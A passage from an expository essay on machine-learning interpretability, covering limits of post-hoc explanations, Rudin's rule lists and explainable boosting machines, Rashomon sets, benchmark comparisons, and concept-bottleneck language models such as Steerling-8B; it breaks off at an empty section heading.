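An explanation that was right about a model may be wrong after the model is retrained, even if the new version predicts equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally good models can rank them differently.

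### Guarantees and ordinary evidence

Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it makes some combination of outputs impossible, which is a strict standard. Suppose an approved applicant gets an anchor with a precision of 95%, and 20 random people satisfy its rule. The chance that the model rejects all 20 is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. Because this is still possible, the framework classes the anchor as uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. But anyone willing to accept a tiny risk of error learns a great deal from the anchor. Günther and colleagues leave high-probability conclusions to future work, so for now their negative result for anchors has little bearing on ordinary statistical use.

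The definition also concerns random other people, while an applicant may care most about one particular case. A rejected applicant who learns that the bank would have approved them with an income of 45,000 has a target. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that, for continuous functions, such a counterfactual remains uninformative even if the applicant also knows that the bank would approve any higher income. This knowledge covers only cases that match the applicant in everything except income, and a random person almost never does. The same applicant would match after a pay rise if nothing else on the form had changed. In practice, they would also be older and might have a different amount of debt, so the counterfactual would no longer guarantee approval.

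Explanations can also be useful when they only suggest what to check. For example, LIME highlighted the word "Posting" for the newsgroup classifier, and a count of the training messages then supplied the evidence. Günther and colleagues accept this use in debugging and exploratory analysis, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm.

Molnar defends imperfect methods more broadly in his essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, which opposes what he calls "explainability perfectionism". He argues that a method can be worth using even if it sometimes misleads, as long as it does more good than harm. In his experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, and plots of many Shapley values reproduce the curves of an additive model. But most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had often seen methods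 disagree. Reading a curve from the plots also requires assuming that it is reasonably smooth between the plotted points, the kind of assumption the theorems show to be necessary. Molnar concedes that the net benefit is hard to measure because that would require a representative sample of real uses.

There is least reason to rely on explanations when the people who provide them have different interests from the people who receive them. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a report of a talk, gives the example of a company that rejects a loan application and has little reason to reveal the real grounds, because applicants could use them to change the outcome. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, conclude that post-hoc explanations can't provide the transparency that the law seeks in such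 settings, and that other mechanisms often could. The theorems from Günther and colleagues apply even when the company is honest and computes every explanation exactly.

### Adding facts about the model

An explanation can become informative when combined with a fact about the model. For a gradient, this could be a distance within which the gradient is stable and a limit on how quickly it changes there. Günther and colleagues prove that this information makes gradients informative even for a class of functions with no overall limit on curvature. For example, the applicant could use the slope of 1 and the curvature limit of 0.1 to see how far to trust the slope.

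Queries alone can't establish that limit, because any finite set of test inputs could miss a sharp bend. The limit has to come from how developers built or trained the model, or from an analysis of its internals. For a tree, the developer can set a maximum depth. But a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, and an ensemble can be far more complicated than any of its trees. The theory doesn't yet measure how much information an explanation carries, so an "informative" explanation of such a model could still be nearly useless.

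Many neural networks have no curvature limit because their slopes jump when an internal switch turns on or off. Between jumps they are exactly linear, and Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative if the recipient knows where the linear pieces begin and end. For example, the four-pixel image model with the score 3a + max(0, b − c) has gradients of 3, 1 and −1 for a, b and c only when b is greater than c. An explanation that includes this condition gives the exact score for every picture that meets it. Someone with a network's weights can work out such conditions, although in a large network each may cover only a tiny region.

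Looking inside a model doesn't help if the explanation is still a list of scores. TreeSHAP reads every branch of a tree, but its exact interventional values are uninformative if the tree's depth is unrestricted. The theorems don't cover probes and sparse autoencoders, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that probes and sparse autoencoders can in principle succeed on a finished model, but that their success isn't guaranteed.

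A path through a decision tree guarantees the score of every input that follows it. In the loan tree, the rule "low income" leads to a leaf with the score 0.2, so every low earner gets that score. This rule is an anchor with 100% precision, and it is informative however deep the tree is. The formal methods in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* aim to provide similar guarantees for other models, and the computation they need depends on the model family. Someone who could only query the loan model couldn't rule out an exception, even after testing a million low earners without finding one.

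## Transparent models for tabular data, and what they cost in accuracy

A rule list offers the same kind of guarantee as a path through a decision tree. It is a chain of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case settles the answer. Rudin gives one that predicts whether police in Broward County, Florida, will arrest someone within two years of their release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
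2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These four lines are the whole model. On the Broward data, it makes correct predictions, false positives and false negatives at rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

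### The case against explaining a black box

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations first because they unavoidably contain errors. The recidivism example raises a further problem, that a surrogate can copy a model's predictions closely and still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear. A linear model cannot accurately fit a curved effect of age, and age correlates with race in these data, so the race term can absorb some of the error even if the score never uses race.

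COMPAS leaves out how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and some may not know it is missing. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about machine learning than it seems. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that the rule list is as accurate as a secret score and more transparent, but not how accurate it is relative to the best trained models. For that, Rudin relies on other studies of recidivism, in which standard and interpretable methods were about equally accurate for many types of crime.

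A short list like this one looks as if someone wrote it from experience, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth adding. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can discard most of them without evaluating them. A case that an early rule catches never reaches the later rules, so they can't correct the early rule's mistakes. If the errors and length penalty from the first two rules already add up to more than the total for the best complete list so far, no list that begins with those rules can be better. On the Broward data, CORELS found the best list and proved that it was the best in under a minute. Older tree methods such as CART, from 1984, pick one split at a time instead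 of searching for the best overall combination. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both proposals matter most if equally accurate interpretable models are common, and Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* disagrees, arguing that interpretable models can't adequately handle many real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Much of this dispute is about accuracy, which researchers can measure.

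### Explainable boosting machines

Rule lists are blunt instruments, since everyone who matches a rule gets the same answer. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a more flexible model that people can still read. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, describe it as an additive model whose curves come from boosted trees. With the pair terms that most versions also allow, its formula is

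$$f(x)=\beta+\sum_k f_k(x_k)+\sum_{j<k}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here β is a constant, each f_k is a curve for one input, and each f_jk is a surface for a pair of inputs. The software usually keeps only a few pairs. For yes-or-no outcomes, f gives the log-odds.

Training resembles ordinary gradient boosting, except that each tree in the main part of the model sees only one input. Take the loan scores from the earlier example, with independent inputs and a mean of 0.425:

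1. Start by predicting 0.425 for everyone.
2. Fit a small tree to the errors using income alone. High earners score 0.225 above the prediction and low earners 0.225 below it.
3. Add only a fraction of that correction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the income curve moves to +0.0225 and −0.0225.
4. Fit the next tree to the remaining errors using the record alone, which moves that curve to +0.0125 and −0.0125.
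5. Return to income and repeat. After 50 rounds, the income curve has reached ±0.224 and the record curve ±0.124.

A real model may contain thousands of trees, but all the trees for income add up to a single function of income. The software can store it as a table with a few hundred entries and draw it as a curve.

The two curves alone can't reproduce the loan scores:

| Type of applicant | Actual score | Curves only | Missing amount |
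|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 0.9 | 0.775 | +0.125 |
| High income, past default | 0.4 | 0.525 | −0.125 |
| Low income, clean record | 0.2 | 0.325 | −0.125 |
| Low income, past default | 0.2 | 0.075 | +0.125 |

The missing amounts depend on both inputs at once, so one pair term for income and record supplies them exactly.

A bump in a curve may reflect only a few unusual rows. EBM software usually checks this by retraining on many resampled copies of the data, which takes a lot of computation. Fang and colleagues change the training so that each curve is a running average of its trees instead of a sum. They can then derive confidence bands mathematically, using an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the number of rows. Their proofs assume that the true relationship is additive, so the bands don't show whether the model is missing interactions.

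### The asthma term

The best-known argument for readable curves comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana and colleagues. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

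The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Using the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept them alive. The team decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed.

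Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on the pneumonia data. Asthma lowered the predicted risk again, but this time a doctor could see the term and set it to zero or make it positive. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem, and correcting the term could even lower the test score, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care.

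The curves helped because a reader could see that the asthma term made no medical sense. An equally misleading term for an obscure blood test might look reasonable.

### When the curves stop being readable

Additive models become harder to read as inputs are added. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two. Caruana and colleagues built a model of hospital readmission with nearly 4,000 inputs. A doctor could still list the largest contributions for one patient, but nobody could take in the whole model. Adding terms for pairs of inputs makes this harder, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of inputs. A model with 37 inputs has 666 possible pairs.

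Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. Suppose the loan data contain two identical income columns, and training uses a learning rate of 0.1. In each round, the first copy corrects a tenth of the remaining error, and the second corrects a tenth of what is left after that. The first copy ends up with about 53% of the effect and the second with 47%. Each curve shows exactly how the model uses its column, but someone who looks at only one will think income matters about half as much as it does. With a learning rate of 1, the first copy would get the whole effect and the second would look useless. Real inputs are rarely identical, but blood pressure readings from two visits come close.

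Interactions make even a small model ambiguous. There are at least two ways to write the complete loan model:

| | Income curve | Record curve | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 0.425 | ±0.225 | ±0.125 | ±0.125 |
| Starting from 0.2 | +0.2 for a high income | 0 | +0.5 for a high income with a clean record |

Both rows give the same score to every applicant. In the first, a clean record seems to add 0.25 by itself, and in the second it seems to add nothing. Software can apply one convention, such as making every curve average zero, but readers still have to combine the curves with the pair terms to see how the record affects a particular applicant's score. Effects that involve three or more inputs don't fit into the formula, and leaving them out can make the model less accurate.

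### Why many good models may include a simple one

Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, used the name "Rashomon effect" for datasets that many different models predict about equally well. It refers to a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a class F whose training loss L is within a chosen margin θ of the lowest:

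$$\{f\in F:\;L(f)\le L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

where f̂ is the model with the lowest loss. With θ = 0.01, for example, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with loan data from FICO, a credit-scoring company. Seven kinds of model had accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, and the most accurate was an interpretable two-layer additive model. Boosted trees reached 72.3%. A single decision tree with seven leaves, which an algorithm found in eight seconds, reached about 72%.

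These models used the data differently. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the input that recorded how much of their revolving credit people had used, the logistic regression's loss rose by 23%, while the two-layer model's loss hardly changed. A faithful explanation of one good model may therefore reveal little about which inputs other good models need, and even less about what causes people to default.

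When many models are good, at least one of them is more likely to be simple, provided that simple models can approximate complex ones. For example, a shallow tree often gives nearly the same predictions as a deeper one. If the good models fill a large enough region in the space of all models, a complex model near the middle of the region has a simple model close to it that is also inside the region, and therefore also good.

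Noise in the outcomes helps to explain why the region is often large. By noise, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, mean randomness that the inputs can't predict, such as whether someone released from prison happens to find a job. Suppose a model has an error rate e, and chance then flips a share ρ of the outcomes. Its error rate becomes

$$e'=e+\rho(1-2e)$$

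If two models have error rates of 5% and 8% and ρ is 20%, the noise raises those rates to 23% and 24.8%, so the gap between them shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8. With a margin θ of 2 points, the second model is outside the Rashomon set before the noise and inside it afterwards.

Noise also makes it harder to tell from a sample which model is better. For the first model, the variance of the loss on a single case rises from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177. Complex models then fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases. When analysts notice this, they switch to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform nearly as well as the best in their class. Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets and found that cross-validation, which tests models on held-out data, selected shallower trees as the noise increased.

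### Where the argument fails

The argument is weakest when there is little noise and the true function is complicated. If a photograph contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", and recognising chairs requires a complicated function of the pixels. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that complex neural networks dominate such problems, but says they "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems" and cannot do so.

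Noise also matters less as the dataset grows. Semenova and colleagues use a bound on overfitting whose main term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows. With a million rows instead of a thousand, the same noise contributes about a thirtieth as much, so a complex model has a better chance of learning fine patterns that are real.

Explaining a finished model is always a noise-free problem, because a black box returns the same output every time for the same input. But those outputs may follow a very complicated function. Rudin and colleagues point out that simplifying a surrogate will therefore generally make it less accurate, even when a simple model trained on the original data would be as accurate as a complex one. For example, a seven-leaf tree may predict a bank's loan defaults as well as boosted trees do, even if no seven-leaf tree can reproduce the boosted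 trees' decisions. I think this is the strongest argument for building interpretable models from the start, because it doesn't depend on any particular explanation method.

The Rashomon argument gives reason to expect a simple, accurate model, but doesn't guarantee one. "Simple" has to include more than linear models. For example, a linear model would have to make the risk of reoffending change steadily with age, when it actually falls and then levels off. Rudin means models that fit on a sheet of paper, such as additive models with curves and well-optimised trees.

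### A test on heart-attack screening

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for Rudin's side in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used a 2022 US health survey with 442,067 respondents, 5.68% of whom said they had been told they'd had a heart attack. They tested how well ten models could identify these people from their other answers. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has had a heart attack than to one who hasn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

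With all 39 inputs, every model scored between 0.8905 and 0.8933, close to the 0.89 that many earlier studies had reported. Two of the inputs were suspicious, though. One was a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and the other was a chest scan, which doctors may order because of a heart attack. A model that uses these answers is partly reading off a diagnosis that doctors have already made. Removing both inputs cost every model about 0.05:

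| Model | AUROC with 37 inputs |
|---|---|
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| Neural network | 0.8432 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8430 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.8428 |
| Random forest | 0.8407 |
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.8407 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 (tabular foundation model) | 0.8395 |

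The additive model scored 0.001 below the best model, TabICL. Out of 1,000 random pairs of people, one with a heart attack and one without, TabICL would rank about one more pair correctly. Before running the tests, Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided to treat differences of up to 0.005 as unimportant, and the additive model was within that margin of every competitor. When they cut the inputs to 15 simple facts that people could report themselves, the additive model had the highest average score, 0.8225, by a tiny margin.

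The result also held on data from the following year. The 2022 models were applied unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, using 34 inputs common to both surveys. The additive model scored 0.8395 and TabICL, again the best, scored 0.8411. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people. TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics chip without caching, which could have made it faster.

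Despite its transparency, the additive model improved as much from the two suspicious inputs as the other models did. Its curves could have made these inputs easier to spot, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues had classified them before training.

They also tested whether editing the curves could make the model fairer. At a threshold meant to catch at least 85% of heart attacks, the additive model caught 89% of those among men but only 75% of those among women. XGBoost had nearly the same gap. The average gap for the additive model over five runs was 12.8 percentage points:

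| Change to the additive model | Remaining gap | People without a heart attack correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 points | 67.9% |
| Remove the sex curve and every pair term with sex | 4.3 points | 64.8% |
| Remove them and add a separate constant for each sex | 1.0 point | 66.4% |
| Keep the curves and use separate thresholds for each sex | 1.3 points | 66.3% |

Removing sex from the model left a third of the gap, because other inputs carry related information. Adding a constant for each sex removed most of the rest, but this amounts to using separate thresholds. The edited model did no better than the ordinary fix in the last row, which also works on a black box. But editing adds a record of exactly what changed, which anyone can inspect and reverse.

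### An answer key for explanation methods

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the additive model to test post-hoc methods, because its exact attributions are known. They ranked the inputs by overall importance in the model, then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how closely the rankings from KernelSHAP and LIME matched this one.

KernelSHAP reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, while LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. If there are no ties, these figures mean that KernelSHAP with 500 samples still put about one in 15 pairs of inputs in the wrong order, and LIME about one in five. Only about six of LIME's top ten inputs were in the true top ten.

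Additive models are about the easiest models to explain, so this is a favourable case for post-hoc explanation. But the test covers only rankings over the whole population, and the errors for a single person could be larger or smaller. LIME's scores also measure something slightly different from the size of each term's contribution, which may account for some of its disagreement.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also compared TreeSHAP's ranking for XGBoost with the additive model's ranking, and the agreement levelled off at 0.884. I wouldn't count the remaining disagreement as a TreeSHAP error, because XGBoost is a different model, and the FICO example shows that equally accurate models can rely on different inputs.

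### A ranking over 51 datasets

The picture changes when the additive model competes on many datasets against newer models. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published the October 2026 standings of TabArena, which compared 99 methods on 51 datasets. TabArena uses Elo ratings, a system from chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. If one method has a rating d points above another, its expected share of wins between them is

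$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A gap of 156 points means the higher-rated model wins 71% of the time, and a gap of 694 points means it wins 98% of the time. A model wins on a dataset if its error is lower, by any amount.

| Method | Elo | Expected wins against the tuned additive model | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (tabular foundation model) | 1,948 | 98% | 3.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,410 | 71% | 17.1% |
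| Explainable boosting machine, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | | 20.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine, default settings | 1,192 | 41% | 22.2% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 19% | 28.0% |

The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average. It gives a better idea of how much less accurate transparent models are. LightGBM would beat the additive model on about seven datasets in ten, but the two averages suggest that its errors are only about 4% smaller. LimiX-2's lead is large by either measure.

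The heart-attack study fits this ranking better than it first appears to. TabArena would count TabICL's lead of 0.001 as a full win, just as it would a lead of 0.1. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tested only older foundation models. On TabArena's 38 classification datasets, Cheng and colleagues list TabICL at 1,405, the additive model at 1,302 and TabPFN v2 at 1,279. The three models finished in the same order on the health survey. The study did not include LimiX-2, at 1,929, or Kumo-Tabular, which leads the overall ranking with 1,957.

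The gaps differ in size, probably partly because of the data. On the health survey, the best model's error, measured as 1 − AUROC, was only 0.6% lower than the additive model's. A gap of 20.6%, the average on TabArena, would have put the best model's AUROC at about 0.875 instead of 0.844. The survey seems to contain little that a complex model could use, since even plain logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model, but on TabArena tuned linear models are 266 points below the additive model. The survey outcome is also noisy, because two people with identical answers can easily differ in whether they have had a heart attack.

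The additive model does especially badly on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. Its rating is 1,150, compared with 1,515 for LightGBM and 2,269 for LimiX-2. The standings don't separate noisy datasets from clean ones, so they can't directly refute Rudin's claim about noisy problems. But they make it risky to assume that an additive model will match the best available model on tabular data in general. That assumption was easier to defend when boosted trees were the main competition.

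As a quick check before searching for an interpretable model, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods on the dataset and comparing their scores. If very different methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model may well match them. The ten models on the health survey would have passed this check easily. A hospital that tries it now should include a current foundation model such as LimiX-2, because older methods can get similar scores while all missing the same pattern.

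## Concept bottlenecks and language models trained to be explained

An additive model is readable partly because its inputs already mean something to people. A doctor can judge a curve showing how the prediction changes with age, but not one for the brightness of a single pixel. For pictures and text, a designer can make the network first compute quantities that people understand, then base its prediction on them. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck.

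### From input to concepts to output

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One part, φ, turns the input x into scores for a list of concepts c that people have named. The other, ψ, predicts the output y from those scores alone:

$$x\;\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}\;c\;\xrightarrow{\;\psi\;}\;y$$

Every training example therefore needs the right answer and a record of which concepts are present. Training minimises a prediction loss, which compares the output with the right answer, and a concept loss, which compares the scores with the recorded concepts:

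$$L_{\text{prediction}}\bigl(\psi(\phi(x)),\,y\bigr)+\lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}\bigl(\phi(x),\,c\bigr)$$

Suppose a network looks at photographs of moles and recommends a specialist whenever its score is above zero. It rates three concepts from 0 to 1, and ψ is a weighted sum:

| Concept | Weight | Network's value | Contribution | After a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
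| Several colours | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wider than 6 mm | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Constant | | | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.4** | **−1.4** |

The network recommends a specialist, mainly because of the border. A doctor can see that the border is smooth and that a hair lies across it, so she sets the border concept to 0. The score drops by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the recommendation changes. A heat map might also have highlighted the edge of the mole, but it would have given her no concept value to correct.

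However, ψ can't use anything missing from the list. If a raised surface also matters and nobody included it, the model has to ignore it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes hybrid designs that add a side channel for such information. This recovers accuracy, but part of the prediction then bypasses the named concepts. CB-LLM, a hybrid for language models, uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel, so that the prediction can't draw on it there.

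### Leakage

A concept's value can carry information about something other than the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the clinic marks suspicious moles with ink, and ink isn't on the list of concepts. A network whose two parts are trained together could return 0.99 for an irregular border with ink beside it and 0.90 for one without. Both values mean "yes", and the concept loss differs little between them (0.01 and 0.11). But if ψ gives the border a weight of 20, the difference of 0.09 moves the score by 1.8, as much as the doctor's correction did. The explanation would attribute this whole change to the border.

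One way to look for leakage is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 and measure the accuracy again. Here, rounding would give the marked and unmarked moles the same concept values, so the model could no longer use the difference between them. A drop in accuracy isn't proof of leakage, though, because rounding can also remove legitimate uncertainty, such as a value of 0.6 for a blurry border.

Leakage makes a concept's label inaccurate, even when the explanation correctly describes how the concept affects the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's numerical contribution correctly predicts the effect of editing it, but the label is incomplete. A standard remedy is to train ψ on the recorded concepts instead of the network's own values, so that training does not reward the network for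 encoding extra information in those values. However, ψ is then not trained on the imperfect values it will receive in use.

### Steerling-8B

A language model needs a much longer list of concepts than a mole classifier. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before the output. *Steerling-8B* (2026) presented it as the first inherently interpretable language model, and a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June.

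To build its list of concepts, Guide Labs cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one. Software then grouped about 500 million tags into just over 33,000 concepts. A smaller model used these concepts to label the training text, about 11 billion passages.

At each position, the transformer produces a vector h. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output layer, but Steerling-8B splits it into three parts:

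$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The vector k̂ is a weighted sum of the directions for named concepts, and û is the same for about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score (or logit) of any token y splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where W_y is the output layer's vector for that token. Suppose the model is about to write "goal" with a score of 5.0. The named concepts might contribute 3.3, of which "football" supplies 2.4, while unnamed concepts contribute 1.1 and the residual 0.6. Setting "football" to zero at this layer, with everything else fixed, would lower the score to exactly 2.6.

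The sum is exact, but that alone guarantees little. Since the residual is defined as the remainder, the three parts would add up correctly even if the concepts were random. They become useful only if training makes the concepts accurate and the residual small. Guide Labs therefore added several pressures to the usual prediction loss:

- **A concept loss** compares the named concepts with the labels. The labels cover whole passages, so the model combines its values across tokens. If three tokens give "football" 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the passage gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
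- **A reconstruction loss** trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss.
- **An independence loss** penalises overlap between named and unnamed concepts.
- **Dropout** deletes the residual at random during training, so the model can't depend on it too heavily.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs initially gave the output layer the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones. It reduced this substitution to half of cases during the main training run and to none by the end of the next stage, because there are no labels when people use the model. From then on, the prediction loss could again push extra information into the concept values. None of the report's four interpretability metrics directly measures this leakage.

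Some of the unnamed concepts are easy to recognise. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters.

### Making absence familiar

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model trained on text in which a mask marks positions that hold no information. Guide Labs uses this mask as the baseline for integrated gradients, so the path runs from the masked input to the real one.

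A mask baseline handles one end of the path better than a blank or zero baseline would, but the points in between are still unusual. Halfway along, each position holds a blend of the mask's vector and the word's vector, whereas the model was trained only on complete masks and complete words. Occlusion would avoid these blends because it replaces each word with a complete mask.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

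The technical report doesn't call a model interpretable in general. It defines the term for a particular kind of attribution and a particular set of edits, and requires five things:

1. **Nativeness:** the scored variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the scores predict how the output will change after an edit, within a stated tolerance.
3. **Validity:** training has prepared the model for edits of that kind.
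4. **Interpretation:** the human description of each variable is accurate.
5. **Coverage:** the scored variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The mole classifier with the ink problem could meet every condition except interpretation. A model whose residual accounts for nearly all of its output would fail coverage, even if its sums were exact.

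The evidence for Steerling-8B is strongest on nativeness and on agreement at the concept layer, both of which follow from the arithmetic. Interpretation is harder to establish. In a blind study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. These ratings support the quality of the list, but the trained model could still use a concept differently from its name. To check this, Guide Labs had a language model compare each name with the tokens that the concept promotes most, and the match averaged 3.77 out of 5. This check can't detect a concept that promotes the right words but also responds to something unrelated in the text.

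Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions before instruction tuning and 89.3% afterwards. In the "goal" example this combined share would be 88%, with 66 points from named concepts, but it could also be 88% in a model whose names explain almost nothing.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure the cost, Guide Labs trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without a concept layer. It used four compute budgets for each type and several model sizes at each budget, then fitted a curve to the best losses. The fitted exponents imply the following improvement each time the compute doubles:

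| Type of model | Without concept layer | With concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 4.1% lower loss | 4.7% lower loss |
| Diffusion | 3.6% lower loss | 4.9% lower loss |

The models with concepts improved slightly faster as compute increased, so the penalty shrank over the tested range. Guide Labs suspects this is partly because the smallest models were at a disadvantage. The list of concepts is the same length at every model size, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one. The report's data support the claim that the penalty didn't grow across a roughly thousandfold range of compute, which is weaker than the report's summary of the penalty as a small, fixed offset.

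The fit to the small models also predicted the large model's loss fairly well. It gave 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. Predictions for models trained with much more compute would be less reliable, because the fit's estimate of the loss approached with unlimited compute ranges from 0.14 to 2.47.

On standard tests, the base model came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests:

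| Model | Average score, base model (7 tests) | Average score, instruction-tuned (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B scores 11% below that. After instruction tuning, the other five average 45.4, and Steerling-8B scores 26% below that. Neither figure isolates the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in their training data and compute, and most don't use diffusion. A cleaner test would compare Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer.

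In one small experiment, removing the residual forced every prediction through the concepts, but reduced capability so much that Guide Labs kept the residual. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models, and report language models that match opaque equivalents. One of their premises is that if the concepts stay the same, the output should too. Steerling-8B doesn't meet this premise, because its residual can change the output without changing any concept.

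### What stays opaque

The concept layer explains only the last step. It can show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the transformer detected that the text was about football. The technical report says that its definition doesn't cover every neuron and attention head.

This matters most when the transformer does the difficult work before the concepts are computed. Suppose the model writes that 17 × 24 is 408. The concept "arithmetic" may have raised the scores of numbers. But each concept changes token scores in fixed proportions, so "arithmetic" favours the same number most, whatever its strength. It can't explain why the model chose 408 here and 391 for 17 × 23. The difference has to come from some other mixture of concepts or from the residual, and the explanation doesn't show how the transformer computed any of these.

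The concept scores may be enough for an auditor who wants to know which topics influenced a paragraph, but someone checking whether the model reasoned correctly would need to look inside the transformer.

### Editing the concepts

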